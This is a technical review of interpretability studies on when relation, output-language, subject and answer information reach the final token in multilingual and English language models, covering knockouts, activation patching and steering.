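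Wei and colleagues list the last noised token and the final token separately, which suggests that the two tokens differ in at least some prompts, but they do not discuss prompts in which they are the same. *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2024), their later account of the same analysis, describes the depth differently. It associates the relation with "mid-to-upper attention layers", although layers 10 to 20 are in the lower half of a 48-layer model. Their main interest was where a model stores relational knowledge, and neither paper compares the relation's timing with the subject's on the same prompts.

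Restoring only the final token's embedding, before the first layer, would show how much the overlap matters, because it removes the noise from that word only. If the answer recovers substantially, the final word itself supplied much of the information that the noise had destroyed. Researchers can also avoid this overlap by keeping the final token clean and noising only words such as "citizen" or "mother tongue", much as the Mistral and Llama 2 experiment did by ending its prompts in a neutral "is".

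## Multilingual models, where blocking and patching disagree

In three multilingual models, attention knockouts do not show relation information reaching the final token strictly before subject information, but patching still transfers the relation before the answer. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues report both results in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024, final version 2025). Their knockout results are the clearest published exception to the order that Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2 and GPT-J. Their patching results also show the final token taking on the language of the answer, a step that could not be detected in English-only studies.

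### Three models and eleven languages

Two of the models are decoder-only: XGLM, with 7.5 billion parameters and 32 layers, and EuroLLM, with 9 billion parameters and 42 layers. The third, mT5-xl, has 3.7 billion parameters and is an encoder-decoder, with 24 layers in each half. Its encoder processes the whole input, and each position there can attend to words on both sides. Its decoder then produces the answer one token at a time. Each decoder layer adds three updates to the final token's state instead of two:

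$$x_N^{\ell} = x_N^{\ell-1} + a_N^{\ell} + c_N^{\ell} + m_N^{\ell}$$

The extra term $c_N^{\ell}$ comes from cross-attention, through which the decoder takes information from the encoder's output states. mT5's prompts have a placeholder where the answer belongs, and the decoder starts from a copy of it. This copy serves as the final token, so the final token in mT5 is never a relation word.

The prompts come from mParaRel, a machine-translated collection of paraphrased fact templates that Fierro and Søgaard (2022) introduced in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*. They found that two older multilingual models often completed paraphrases of the same fact differently in English, and even more often in other languages. For the recall experiments, Fierro and colleagues tried every available template for each fact and picked one at random from those the model completed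 correctly, so their results cover only wordings that worked.

The number of correct facts varied so much that they excluded several languages from the analysis of the decoder-only models:

| Language | XGLM | EuroLLM | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,812 | 2,332 | 1,543 |
| Spanish | 1,380 | 1,913 | 1,192 |
| Vietnamese | 1,646 | 779 | 993 |
| Turkish | 418 | 799 | 1,058 |
| Russian | 830 | 1,680 | 683 |
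| Ukrainian | 213 | 1,244 | 456 |
| Arabic | 811 | 1,790 | 488 |
| Korean | 116 (dropped) | 308 | 630 |
| Japanese | 6 (dropped) | 42 (dropped) | 358 |
| Hebrew | 13 (dropped) | 107 (dropped) | 565 |
| Persian | 7 (dropped) | 31 (dropped) | 406 |

Some of the remaining languages were not on the developers' pretraining lists. XGLM's list omits Ukrainian and EuroLLM's omits Vietnamese, although each model evidently learned some of the omitted language.

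### Two relation peaks

The knockouts followed the original design. Each window covered a little under a fifth of the network's layers, or six layers in XGLM, seven in EuroLLM and four in mT5. In mT5, the researchers blocked cross-attention from the decoder's final token to the chosen words in the encoder.

Blocking the subject did the most damage in the later layers of all three models, as in GPT-2. In XGLM, blocking the other words did the most damage in the early layers but still had an effect up to the final layer. In EuroLLM and mT5, the effect of blocking them had two peaks, one early and one late. The early relation peak therefore appears in all three models, but the relation words continue to matter after the subject starts to.

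Fierro and colleagues suggest that these models may process the relation and the output language at different stages. The words outside the subject supply both. In "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is"), they indicate that the answer should be a capital and should be in Spanish. A knockout removes both kinds of information. If a model then lost the language information and answered a Russian prompt with "Moscow" instead of "Москва", the result would look the same as a failure to recall the fact. Knockouts alone therefore cannot show which layers bring in the relation, so the researchers turned to patching.

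The first-position effect, which Endy and colleagues found strongest in the final layers, could also contribute to the late effect in the decoder-only models. Fierro and colleagues did not repeat the knockouts with the first token left visible. The first-position explanation fits mT5 less well, because every position in its encoder can attend to every other, so the attention mask is the same for the first position as for the others.

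mT5 differed in one more way. Blocking the final token's access to itself hurt its predictions, while the same block had a negligible effect in XGLM and EuroLLM. The researchers suspect that this token tells the decoder which gap in the input to fill.

### France, Germany and four possible answers

For the first patching experiment, the researchers sampled 1,000 pairs of English prompts that differed in both subject and relation. In their example, the donor is "The capital of France is" and the receiver is "The language spoken in Germany is". They patched the final token's state at one layer at a time. Each of the four possible answers has a different meaning:

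| Answer | Relation | Subject | What the patch transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Receiver's | Receiver's | Neither part of the donor's question |
| Berlin | Donor's | Receiver's | The request for a capital, but not France |
| French | Receiver's | Donor's | France, but not the request for a capital |
| Paris | Donor's | Donor's | The donor's answer, or everything needed to produce it |

In all three models, patches in the middle layers began to produce answers like "Berlin", and patches in later layers produced answers like "Paris". If subject information had reached the final token first, answers like "French" should have dominated at some stage, but the researchers don't describe one. Wang, Whyte and Xu had found the same progression in an English-centred model with a single fixed template, whereas these prompts use many different wordings.

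The switch from "Berlin" to "Paris" happened at the layers where extraction events were most common for English prompts. Fierro and colleagues use this result to check the extraction measure. If the final token's state had held the answer much earlier in a form that the vocabulary projection fails to show, patches from those earlier layers would already have produced "Paris".

The patches also help explain the late relation peak in EuroLLM. When a middle-layer patch produces "Berlin", the final token can still attend to "The language spoken in" in all the layers above. If the late peak came from the final token collecting the relation a second time, the model should often have used the receiver's relation and answered "German". At least in the pairs that yielded "Berlin", then, the late contribution of those words did not determine which attribute the model gave. They may instead have contributed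 the output language, which was English in both prompts and so could not have affected the result.

### When the answer's language enters

To find out when language information reaches the final token, the researchers kept the relation constant and changed the language and the subject. The donor prompt was always in English and the receiver prompt was in another language, for example "France's capital is" and "La capital de Alemania es". An answer of "Berlin" rather than the Spanish "Berlín" would mean that the final token's state contained the donor's language but not yet its answer. "París" would mean that the state contained the donor's answer but not its language.

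The first kind of answer was far more common. The ranges below cover the languages that the researchers kept for each model.

| Model | Receiver's answer, in English ("Berlin") | Donor's answer, in the receiver's language ("París") |
|---|---|---|
| XGLM | 16–51% of pairs | 0–9% |
| EuroLLM | 16–76% | 0–7% |
| mT5 | 20–38% | 0–1% |

These answers were most frequent for patches at the beginning of the extraction phase, so the language seems to reach the final token just before the answer does. In the decoder-only models, patches at somewhat lower layers usually left the probability of the receiver's correct answer almost unchanged, and for some languages they increased it. At that depth, the English state apparently specified that the answer should be a capital, and the model could still give that answer in the receiver's language.

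This could also happen if the patch had transferred nothing, so the researchers ran a third experiment in which the subject stayed the same and both the relation and the language changed. They inserted the state from "France's capital is" into "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is"). If the model then answers "París", the relation came from the donor and the language from the receiver. With Russian receivers, patching produced this kind of answer in 65% of XGLM's pairs and 62% of EuroLLM's. The reverse combination, which would be "French" in this example, appeared in 4% and 9%.

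In the decoder-only models, the final token receives the relation first, the output language second and the answer last. Fierro and colleagues describe the final token's state as a function vector, which triggers a particular operation when inserted into another prompt. This vector makes the model retrieve a certain attribute of whatever subject that prompt contains and, from a later layer on, give it in a certain language. The relation's part of the vector works across languages, since a vector taken from an English prompt can trigger the retrieval in a Russian or Korean one.

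Because every donor was in English, however, the experiments cannot show whether other languages enter at the same point. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, give a reason to doubt that they do. They patched final-token states between translation prompts in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. Donor states from prompts to translate into English switched the output to English at around layer 16. The patches worked equally well when the donor state came from an unrelated sentence or was averaged over many sentences. At their best layer, they produced English in 68% to 94% of cases. For pairs of closely related target languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, the switch came at around layer 24 and succeeded in only about a tenth of cases.

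English may therefore be a default that a patch can easily trigger, while choosing another language may depend on later layers or on information at other positions. Patching from a Turkish donor into a Korean receiver would test whether the language stage in XGLM and EuroLLM also applies to languages other than English.

### Three other orders for language

Other studies place the language differently, partly because they use different tasks. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) patched the final token of Llama 2 7B while it translated single words. In one setup, the correct answer was "book" in Italian for the donor prompt and "lemon" in Chinese for the receiver prompt. Patches in layers 0 to 11 left the answer as "lemon" in Chinese. From layer 12 the model gave "lemon" in Italian, and from about layer 16 it gave "book" in Italian, so the language came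 before the content.

Fierro and colleagues argue that the target language in a translation prompt plays the same role as the relation in "The capital of France is", because each specifies what is being asked for. On this reading, the translation and fact-recall results are consistent, although they appear to conflict. In both tasks, the final token receives this information before it receives information about the word being translated or the subject.

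In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) compared the final token's states across languages in Llama 2 7B and the smaller BLOOM-560M, using prompts that all ended in a translation of "The answer is:". In Llama 2, the states for questions about different relations began to diverge at around layer 9, those for the same relation but different answers from layer 12, and those for the same fact in different languages only from layer 28. They interpreted this as the model processing the relation first, then the answer, then the language.

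Relation information again arrives first, though similarity between states does not show what controls the output. The layer 12 result is also ambiguous, because prompts with the same relation but different answers must have different subjects. Their states could start to diverge when subject information arrives, before the model has found the answer. A separate logit lens analysis supports the paper's interpretation, since the correct answer also started to climb the vocabulary ranking at about layer 12.

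The late language stage may be different from what the patches detected. In Llama 2, the correct answer rose in the ranking in both the target language and English up to layer 28. After that, the English version fell while the target-language version kept rising. This looks like the model converting an answer into the required language, whereas a patch that changes "Berlín" to "Berlin" shows only that the state already contained information about which language to use. A model could receive that information before it has an answer and use it many layers later.

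Qian and Scherrer's results are consistent with both events. In Gemma 3, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, donors began to transfer the content of a sentence one layer after the switch to English, and specific non-English languages settled seven to ten layers after the content. Their prompts do not separate a subject from a relation, so the results do not show where the relation falls in this sequence.

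### Timing in an encoder-decoder

In mT5, the relation and the output language reached the final token at about the same depth. Patches transferred the relation in decoder layers 15 to 21 and the language in layers 15 to 19. When the researchers changed both at once, they rarely saw one transfer without the other. Answers with the donor's relation in the receiver's language appeared in at most 6% of pairs for any language. Answers with the receiver's relation in English were somewhat more common, at 8% to 26%, so the language probably came first, if either did.

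Fierro and colleagues attribute the difference to what the final token can attend to. Every layer of mT5's decoder attends to the same final encoder states, so collecting the relation and the language at separate depths has no benefit. In a decoder-only model, the states at the other positions keep changing from layer to layer, and the model may learn to move each kind of information to the final token at the layer where it is easiest to use. They leave open whether mT5 represents the relation and the language separately.

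mT5 is therefore a useful test of the idea that the relation arrives first in GPT-2 only because relation words need less processing than a subject does. In mT5, the encoder finishes processing the subject before the decoder's first layer runs. If the difference in processing were the only cause of the order, the decoder could take in the subject as early as the relation. But blocking the subject still hurt most in the later decoder layers, and patches still produced answers like "Berlin" before answers like "Paris". Something else must delay the subject in this model. The decoder may need the relation to pick the right attribute, as in the query account, but a single model with an unusual design is weak evidence for this.

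The same results weaken the proposed explanation that the early relation peak reflects the relation and the late one reflects the language. Under that explanation, a model in which relation and language information arrive together should have a single peak, but mT5 has two. Its early peak is also well below layer 15, where patches first transfer the relation. The decoder may take in some relation information early and refresh it later from the encoder. The receiver's own relation could then overwrite an early patch.

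### Extraction by MLPs

Attention did most of the extraction in GPT-2 and GPT-J, but in XGLM and EuroLLM the MLPs also played a prominent role. To check that the MLPs were not just repeating an answer that attention had already extracted, Fierro and colleagues counted the MLP extractions that had no attention extraction before them. For most languages, the MLPs extracted answers on their own. English was the exception, with attention dominating as in GPT-2. In mT5, cross-attention did most of the extraction, with peaks at layers 19 and 22, and the MLPs were secondary.

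The language stage may explain the English exception. An extraction is counted only when there is an exact match with the predicted token. If attention brings in "Berlin", or a language-neutral form of it, and an MLP turns it into "Берлин", the extraction would be attributed to the MLP even though attention retrieved the fact. This could not happen with an English prompt. Counting the answer in any language as an extraction would show how much of the MLPs' share of extractions is translation.

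Causal tracing gives separate evidence that late MLPs matter. After adding noise to the subject, Fierro and colleagues restored clean MLP updates in windows covering about 12% of the layers. In all three models, restoring the MLPs shortly before the last layers strongly affected the answer, an effect that Meng and colleagues had not seen in GPT-2. The comparison is not exact, because Meng and colleagues measured the recovered probability, while Fierro and colleagues relied mainly on the raw output score. The choice of measure can affect the results. In XGLM, an important group of early MLPs showed up in the scores but not in the probabilities.

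### What different word orders add

The eleven languages differ in word order. English, Spanish, Vietnamese, Russian and Ukrainian usually put the verb between the subject and the object. Turkish, Korean, Japanese and Persian put the verb last, and Arabic and Hebrew put it first. Within each model, the knockout curves were fairly similar for all the languages analysed. The continuing relation effect in XGLM and the two peaks in EuroLLM and mT5 are therefore unlikely to be specific to one grammar. They also do not seem to come from using languages other than English, which suggests that the difference from GPT-2 comes from the models.

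Although the study covers many languages, its evidence on word order is limited. It kept only one verb-final language for XGLM, Turkish, and two for EuroLLM, Turkish and Korean. The decoder-only models also needed templates that end just before the answer, which are scarce in languages that put a verb after it. Turkish had 2,278 usable examples and Korean 1,444, compared with more than 4,000 for Spanish, even though for these languages the researchers relaxed their requirement that every fact be available in all the others. The remaining prompts are those most similar in structure to English prompts.

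A language's usual word order is also not the same as the order of subject and relation in a prompt. English allows both "The capital of France is" and "France's capital is", and choosing templates at random mixes such forms within a language. Unlike Geva and colleagues, Fierro and colleagues did not separate prompts that open with the subject from prompts that open with the relation. The restriction on templates does not apply to mT5, because the gap it fills can be anywhere in the sentence. But its encoder can attend in both directions, so similar curves across word orders are less surprising in mT5.

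The patching results vary more between languages than the knockout curves do. The next table gives the share of pairs in which an English patch changed the relation but left the answer in the receiver's language, as with "París" in the Spanish example.

| Receiver's language | Usual place of the verb | XGLM | EuroLLM | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Middle | 18% | 42% | 1% |
| Vietnamese | Middle | 9% | 4% | 1% |
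| Russian | Middle | 65% | 62% | 6% |
| Ukrainian | Middle | 17% | 66% | 4% |
| Turkish | End | 36% | 57% | 3% |
| Korean | End | 41% | 71% | 2% |
| Arabic | Beginning | 40% | 53% | 2% |

The relation could transfer separately even in languages whose word order differs from that of English. Turkish, Korean and Arabic all had higher rates than Spanish and Vietnamese in both decoder-only models. Some of the samples are small, though. The Korean figure for XGLM comes from 46 pairs in a language the researchers had dropped from the main analysis, and the Ukrainian figure comes from 35.

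The evidence for a separate relation stage is weakest in two cases where the language is missing from the model's pretraining list. For Vietnamese in EuroLLM, the reverse combination, with the receiver's relation answered in English, was more common than the expected one, at 8% against 4%. For Ukrainian in XGLM, the two were equally common. Missing training data cannot be the whole reason, because the evidence was also weak for Vietnamese in XGLM, which was trained on it. There, the expected combination appeared 9% of the time and the reverse 7%.

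## Measuring the gap in four models by patching the final token

Agarwal tested the order most directly, by patching the final token's state in four models and recording the layers at which the relation and the answer began to transfer. At the main threshold, the relation began to transfer 10 to 16 layers before the answer in every model. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the two curves could hardly have come out in the opposite order. Patches between prompts with different subjects avoid this problem and support the same order.

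### Two kinds of transfer

The models are Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers), Llama-3-8B (32), Qwen2.5-3B (36) and Phi-2 (32). Agarwal used eight families of short prompts:

| Family | Template | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | The capital of … is | 33 |
| Language | The official language of … is | 33 |
| Past tense | The past tense of … is | 21 |
| Present participle | The present participle of … is | 21 |
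| Plural | The plural of … is | 27 |
| Opposite | The opposite of … is | 12 |
| Comparative | The comparative form of … is | 12 |
| Chemical symbol | The chemical symbol for … is | 12 |

The item that fills the blank serves as the subject, whether it is a country, a verb or an element. The paper calls this item the entity.

In the relation transfer test, the donor and receiver prompts have the same subject but different relations. If the receiver prompt is about the capital of France and the donor prompt is about its official language, the patch succeeds when the model outputs "French". In the entity transfer test, the prompts have the same relation but different subjects. If the donor prompt is instead about the capital of Japan, the patch succeeds when the model outputs "Tokyo".

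Agarwal tested every second layer and defined the onset as the first tested layer where more than 40% of patches succeed, provided that the next tested layer also exceeds 40%:

$$\ell_{\text{onset}} = \min\{\ell : T(\ell) > 0.4 \ \text{ and } \ T(\ell+2) > 0.4\}$$

Here $T(\ell)$ is the success rate at layer $\ell$. The second condition keeps a single-layer spike from counting as an onset. This definition gives the relation onset for relation transfer and what the paper calls the entity onset for entity transfer, although "answer onset" describes the latter better.

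The success rates are weighted averages. The relation curve weights six relation pairs equally and the entity curve weights the eight families equally, so countries do not dominate just because there are more of them.

### The onset layers

| Model | Relation onset | Answer onset | Gap in layers | Gap as share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 18 | 12 | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10 | 20 | 10 | 31% |
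| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 32 | 16 | 44% |
| Phi-2 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 31% |

The paper describes the gaps as 10 to 16 "tested layers", but these numbers include untested layers. Agarwal tested only every second layer, so the gaps span five to eight tested layers. The spacing also makes each onset uncertain by one layer, so a measured gap of 12 layers could be 11 or 13.

Across the four models, the relation onset ranges from 21% to 44% of the model's depth and the answer onset from 63% to 89%, so the two ranges do not overlap. The figures for Llama-3-8B are close to those from the earlier transplants by Wang, Whyte and Xu, in which the relation began to transfer at about layer 9 of 32 and the answer at about layer 18.

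### Other thresholds

The 40% threshold is arbitrary, so Agarwal repeated the calculation with thresholds from 20% to 50%. Each cell gives the relation onset, the answer onset and the gap in brackets.

| Model | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6, 16 (10) | 6, 18 (12) | 6, 18 (12) | 14, 18 (4) |
| Llama-3-8B | 4, 18 (14) | 6, 20 (14) | 10, 20 (10) | 14, 20 (6) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12, 32 (20) | 14, 32 (18) | 16, 32 (16) | 22, 32 (10) |
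| Phi-2 | 8, 22 (14) | 12, 24 (12) | 14, 24 (10) | 18, 24 (6) |

Relation information reaches the final token before subject information in all 16 combinations of model and threshold, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 40% to 50% shrinks the gap from 12 layers to 4 in Llama-3.2-3B. Across the four models, the gap shrinks from 31–44% of the model's depth to 14–28%.

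Almost all of this change comes from the relation onset. Raising the threshold from lowest to highest moves the relation onset 8 to 10 layers later and the answer onset at most 2 layers later. Relation transfer therefore builds up gradually over many layers, while answer transfer appears within a few. Because the relation onset depends so much on the threshold, no single number describes the gap well.

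The slope could mean that each prompt's relation reaches the final token gradually, or that some relations transfer much earlier than others. If three of the six relation pairs transferred fully at layer 6 and the other three only at layer 14, the average would stay at 50% between those layers, and the onsets would look like those of Llama-3.2-3B. Separate curves for each pair would distinguish these possibilities.

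The 16 combinations are closer to four independent results than to 16, because each model contributes the same two curves read at four heights. If one curve rises well before the other, the order will be the same at most heights. The four results are also not fully independent, since they all come from the same prompts and two of the four models belong to the Llama 3 family.

### Why the relation curve could hardly come second

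In both tests, the donor's own answer counts as success, so once the final token's state contains a finished answer, copying it counts as success.

The next table shows what the model should answer if the donor's state can pass on only one kind of information. The receiver prompt is always a request for the capital of France.

| What the state passes on | Donor: language of France | Donor: capital of Japan | Donor: language of Japan |
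|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing usable | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| The relation | French | Paris | French |
| The subject's identity | Paris | Tokyo | Tokyo |
| The finished answer | French | Tokyo | Japanese |

The first two donors come from the relation and entity transfer tests. If a model had no separate relation stage and produced its answer in a single step at layer 20, both curves would rise there, and the relation onset would equal the answer onset. The relation onset cannot come after the layer where answers start to transfer, apart from small differences between the prompts in each average.

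The entity curve could rise clearly first only if the final token carried the subject's identity before it carried the relation, in a form that the upper layers use instead of the receiver's own subject. The measured curves rule this out for these prompts. This is a real finding, but a more limited one than readers might infer from the 16 out of 16 result.

The method does not predetermine the size of the gap, and the lower part of the relation curve is informative. Agarwal reports that entity transfer stays at or near 0% at several tested layers where relation transfer already exceeds 40% to 80%. If the patches were not copying "Tokyo" at those layers, they were probably not copying "French" either.

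That inference is not fully justified, because the shared subject could make "French" easier to copy. The receiver's state at "France" probably contains "French" as one of the country's attributes, so even a weak signal for the word in the patched state might be enough to make the model output it. The state at "France" would not boost "Tokyo" in this way. Only the third donor in the table avoids this problem.

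### Patches between different subjects

Agarwal used the third kind of donor in two experiments, a "wrong-entity" control and a "both-change" competition. As in the earlier patching studies that changed both parts of the question, the answer "French" means that the patch transferred only the relation, and "Japanese" means that it copied the donor's answer.

| Model | Layer where relation-only transfer peaks | Relation-only transfer there | Copying there | Layer where copying overtakes |
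|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 82% | 4% | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14 | 79% | 0% | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 | 81% | 0% | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 20 | 86% | 11% | 24 |

This is the best evidence in the study, because copying cannot produce "French". At the peak layers, about four in five patches transferred the relation but kept the receiver's subject. Copying became more common than relation-only transfer four to six layers later.

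The layer where copying takes over matches the answer onset in three models and is two layers earlier in Llama-3-8B. The peak layer of relation-only transfer is the same in both experiments for every model. The paper treats this match as convergent evidence, but it adds little evidence because both experiments use the same example of a donor and receiver and so should agree.

The reported rates are all consistent with a total of 132 patches in these experiments. Pairing capital with language (33 items), past tense with present participle (21) and opposite with comparative (12), each in both directions, would give that total, so these are probably the paper's six relation pairs. If so, plurals and chemical symbols would contribute only to the entity tests, and just a third of the weight in the relation curve would come from questions about countries.

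This matters because Wang, Whyte and Xu found the reverse order in their causal traces for grammatical questions. If the total is right, half of the 132 patches concern countries and half concern words. Llama-3-8B transferred the relation alone least often, in 104 of the 132 patches. Even if all 28 failures were among the questions about words, 38 of those 66 patches would still have transferred the relation alone. So the reverse order does not seem to apply to most of the questions about words, though separate results for each family would be a better check.

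### Random, identical and unrelated donors

Three controls test whether patching itself could produce these results. When Agarwal inserted random vectors, the model gave the relation-only answer or the donor's answer in at most 0.8% of cases at any layer. This test is easy to pass because a random vector is unlikely to produce the one word that would count. Copying a prompt's own state back into it left the answer unchanged at least 99.2% of the time, which mainly confirms that the code works.

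Unrelated donors are a better comparison because their states come from real prompts. They produced the relation-only answer in at most 3% of cases, so the "French" answers in the middle layers depend on the donor's question. But in the late layers, unrelated donors overwrote the receiver's answer in 92% to 97% of cases. By that depth, the final token's state contains a prediction that replaces the receiver's own, whatever the donor's question.

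### The answer's arrival and the subject's arrival

The overwriting by unrelated donors suggests that entity transfer succeeds when the patched state determines the answer. If the state contains "Japan" but not yet "Tokyo", the upper layers may still retrieve the capital from the receiver's own "France" and output "Paris". The subject's identity could therefore be present at the final token for many layers before the answer onset without affecting the curve.

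The both-change competition does not show when the subject's identity reaches the final token. Agarwal counts "Japanese" as a win for the entity, but that answer requires the donor's relation as well as its subject. "Tokyo" would show that the subject had transferred alone, but it has no category of its own and presumably counts as "mixed". The evidence therefore shows only that the relation controls the output before the answer does.

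Other studies suggest that subject information can arrive before the answer. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) applied the logit lens to the final token of question-and-answer prompts. When they asked GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland, "Poland" ranked first at layer 18, and the MLP update at layer 19 replaced it with "Warsaw". They then inserted this update while the model processed a repeating sequence of three random words and a country, cut off just before the country would appear again. The update raised the rank of the country's capital and put it first in 21% of cases. In most of the other models they tested, which had up to 176 billion parameters, the subject also appeared before the answer.

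Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, found something similar in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using questions with several correct answers, such as naming a country's cities. In the middle layers, attention updates to the final token raised the score of the country's name. The MLPs then raised the cities' scores from the middle layers upward, more strongly than attention did.

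Both studies rely on decoding for the timing, but "Poland" can be decodable at a layer without controlling the output there, so their findings are still compatible with the patching results. The country's name could reach the final token at about the same depth as the relation, or even earlier, and have no effect on the answer until the upper layers use it.

### Patching the subject's own token

A late answer onset might also mean that the model has no usable information about the subject until late. To test this, Agarwal compared patches at the final token with patches at the subject's token, using 83 pairs of prompts with the same relation but different subjects.

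In the early and middle layers, patches at the subject's token produced the donor's answer in 90% to 100% of cases, while patches at the final token did so in about 2.4%, or two pairs. The result reversed in the late layers, where patches at the final token succeeded in 88% to 97% of cases and patches at the subject's token in 2% to 4%. The switch came at layers 18 to 20 in Llama-3.2-3B, 20 to 22 in Llama-3-8B, 32 in Qwen2.5-3B and 24 to 26 in Phi-2, at or just above each model's answer onset.

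Patching the subject's token is guaranteed to work in the lowest layers, because replacing the embedding of "France" with that of "Japan" turns the prompt into one about Japan. The patches also keep working until well past the middle of the network, which is more informative because it means the upper layers must still be using information from the subject's position. By the time the patches stop working, the model has already extracted the information it uses from that position. This supports the late extraction step in the three-step account, using an intervention at a different position.

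The paper concludes that the delay comes from moving the subject information to the final token. The experiment shows that the information that decides the answer moves late, but both curves would look the same if the name "France" had already reached the final token at layer 8 without affecting the output. The templates also put the relation first, so the state at "Japan" may already contain "Tokyo", and a patch there in the middle layers might carry the answer as well as the country.

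### Steering with relation and entity directions

In the fourth experiment, Agarwal added a vector to the final token's state instead of replacing the state:

$$x_N^{\ell} \leftarrow x_N^{\ell} + \alpha v$$

The strength $\alpha$ was 1. A relation direction $v$ is the average difference between the states of prompts that share a subject but have different relations. An entity direction comes from a single pair of prompts that share a relation but have different subjects. The table gives the share of cases where the vector produced the intended answer.

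| Model | Relation, middle layers | Entity, middle layers | Relation, late layers | Entity, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63% | 7% | 61% | 87% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77% | 16% | 59% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62% | 1% | 41% | 43% |
| Phi-2 | 68% | 25% | 76% | 86% |

Random directions succeeded in at most 1.5% of cases. Averaging over many subjects removes most of what is specific to any one of them, so a vector that represents "language instead of capital" for 33 countries contains little about French in particular. Its success in the middle layers is therefore further evidence of a relation signal separate from the answer.

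The entity half may largely repeat the entity transfer test. If $x_F$ and $x_J$ are the final token's states for the capitals of France and Japan, and the direction is their unscaled difference, then

$$x_F + (x_J - x_F) = x_J$$

Adding the vector to the France prompt at full strength would recreate the donor's state, which is the same intervention as a patch.

Relation directions also kept working in the late layers, and in Phi-2 they worked better there than in the middle layers. The final token's state at that depth must therefore still allow the model to output a different attribute of the same subject. So the relation still matters after the answer onset, even though the model gives the donor's answer when that answer and the relation conflict directly.

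### Word order, wording and model size

All eight templates are short, put the relation before the subject and end in a neutral "is". Because the order is fixed, the study cannot show whether the gap persists in prompts such as "France's capital is". Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompts tested. In the causal traces by Wang, Whyte and Xu, the gap was less clear when the relation came first, so the gap could also be wider with other word orders.

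The four models have roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. In an earlier study, *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) patched the final token in 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included two sets of factual questions. Most of the other tasks involved questions about information in the prompt, such as the city where a story takes place. The donor and receiver prompts could differ in both the request and the text it applied to.

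In 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task studied, patching at the best layer made the model apply the donor's request to the receiver's text. The correct token for that request and text kept at least 70% of its normal probability. In Pythia-2.8B, on questions about stories, patches below about layer 13 changed nothing, patches at layers 15 and 16 transferred only the question, and patches above layer 27 copied the donor's answer. In Llama 2 70B, transfer of the request peaked at layer 42 of 80 for factual recall.

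Variengien and Winsor's results extend the evidence for the relation-only stage to a model almost nine times as large as Llama-3-8B. Their factual prompts also put the relation first, as in "What is the capital of France?", so the evidence for facts is still limited to that word order. For the story questions, though, patching worked even when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after, so the transferred state represented the request regardless of where the question appeared.

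They also compared the model's components after a patch with the same components in an ordinary prompt that contained the donor's question and the receiver's story. In Pythia-2.8B, the direct contributions of the attention heads and MLPs differed by less than 12% on average. This makes it less likely that the patch itself causes relation-only answers by setting off an unusual process.

### A relation that the model has to infer

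In all these prompts, words such as "capital" name the relation. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, studied a relation that the model must work out from two other words. One prompt says that a conference runs between January 13 and March 13, and that this is the same time as between May 13 and a date that the model must complete. The answer is July. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the three months as numbers, the model needs the interval $\gamma$ and then the answer $D$:

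$$\gamma = B - A \pmod{12}, \qquad D = C + \gamma \pmod{12}$$

The interval corresponds to the relation, and the third month corresponds to the subject. The task is arithmetic on a cycle, not factual recall, but it raises the same question of when each piece of information reaches the final token. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, which had the right month among its top three predictions for 85% of the prompts.

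The researchers ran all 1,728 combinations of three months and split the final token's state $\phi$ into parts according to which months each part depends on. The part that depends jointly on the first two months is

$$h_{AB} = \mathbb{E}_C[\phi] - \mu - h_A - h_B$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_C[\phi]$ is the average state over all values of the third month, $\mu$ is the overall average, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the separate effects of the first two months. Neither month alone determines the interval, so information about the interval must be in $h_{AB}$. Another term, $h_{ABC}$, depends on all three months together and can represent the answer.

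Removing $h_{AB}$ from the final token reduced accuracy most at layers 15 to 17 of 32, while removing $h_{ABC}$ reduced it sharply from about layer 18. Keeping only the average and $h_{AB}$ preserved accuracy until about layer 17. From layer 18, keeping only the average and $h_{ABC}$ gave better accuracy than the unmodified model. The steering results fit this division. Shifting the interval changed the answer most effectively at layers 15 to 17, and shifting the answer representation worked from layer 18.

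The change at layer 18 is close to Agarwal's results for Llama-3-8B, where copying overtook relation-only transfer at layer 18 and the answer onset was at layer 20. The interval starts to matter later than the relation onset at layer 10, perhaps because the model must first compute the interval from two months.

Arora and colleagues also tested whether the later stage depends on the earlier one, which Agarwal's patches cannot show. They removed $h_{AB}$ at layer 15, let the model continue normally and measured $h_{ABC}$ again. $h_{ABC}$ did not rise at layer 18 as it usually does, and it stayed much weaker than normal in the remaining layers.

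The model could have reached the same month without this dependence, by computing $C - A$ first and then adding $B$. The final token's state also contained organised information about $C$ and $A$, but removing it had little effect on accuracy. For this task, then, the model forms its answer from the interval already represented at the final token.

The same sequence appeared in all seven models, which had 3 to 24 billion parameters, and for weekdays and musical notes as well as months. The change was more gradual in the two Gemma models. This study also doesn't test word order, because every prompt gives the two words that define the interval before the third word. It doesn't establish when the third month reaches the final token either. The models remained accurate when the researchers removed that month from the final token's state in the middle layers. This shows that the models can still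 collect the month later, but it may normally be there already.

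## One Llama model measured three ways

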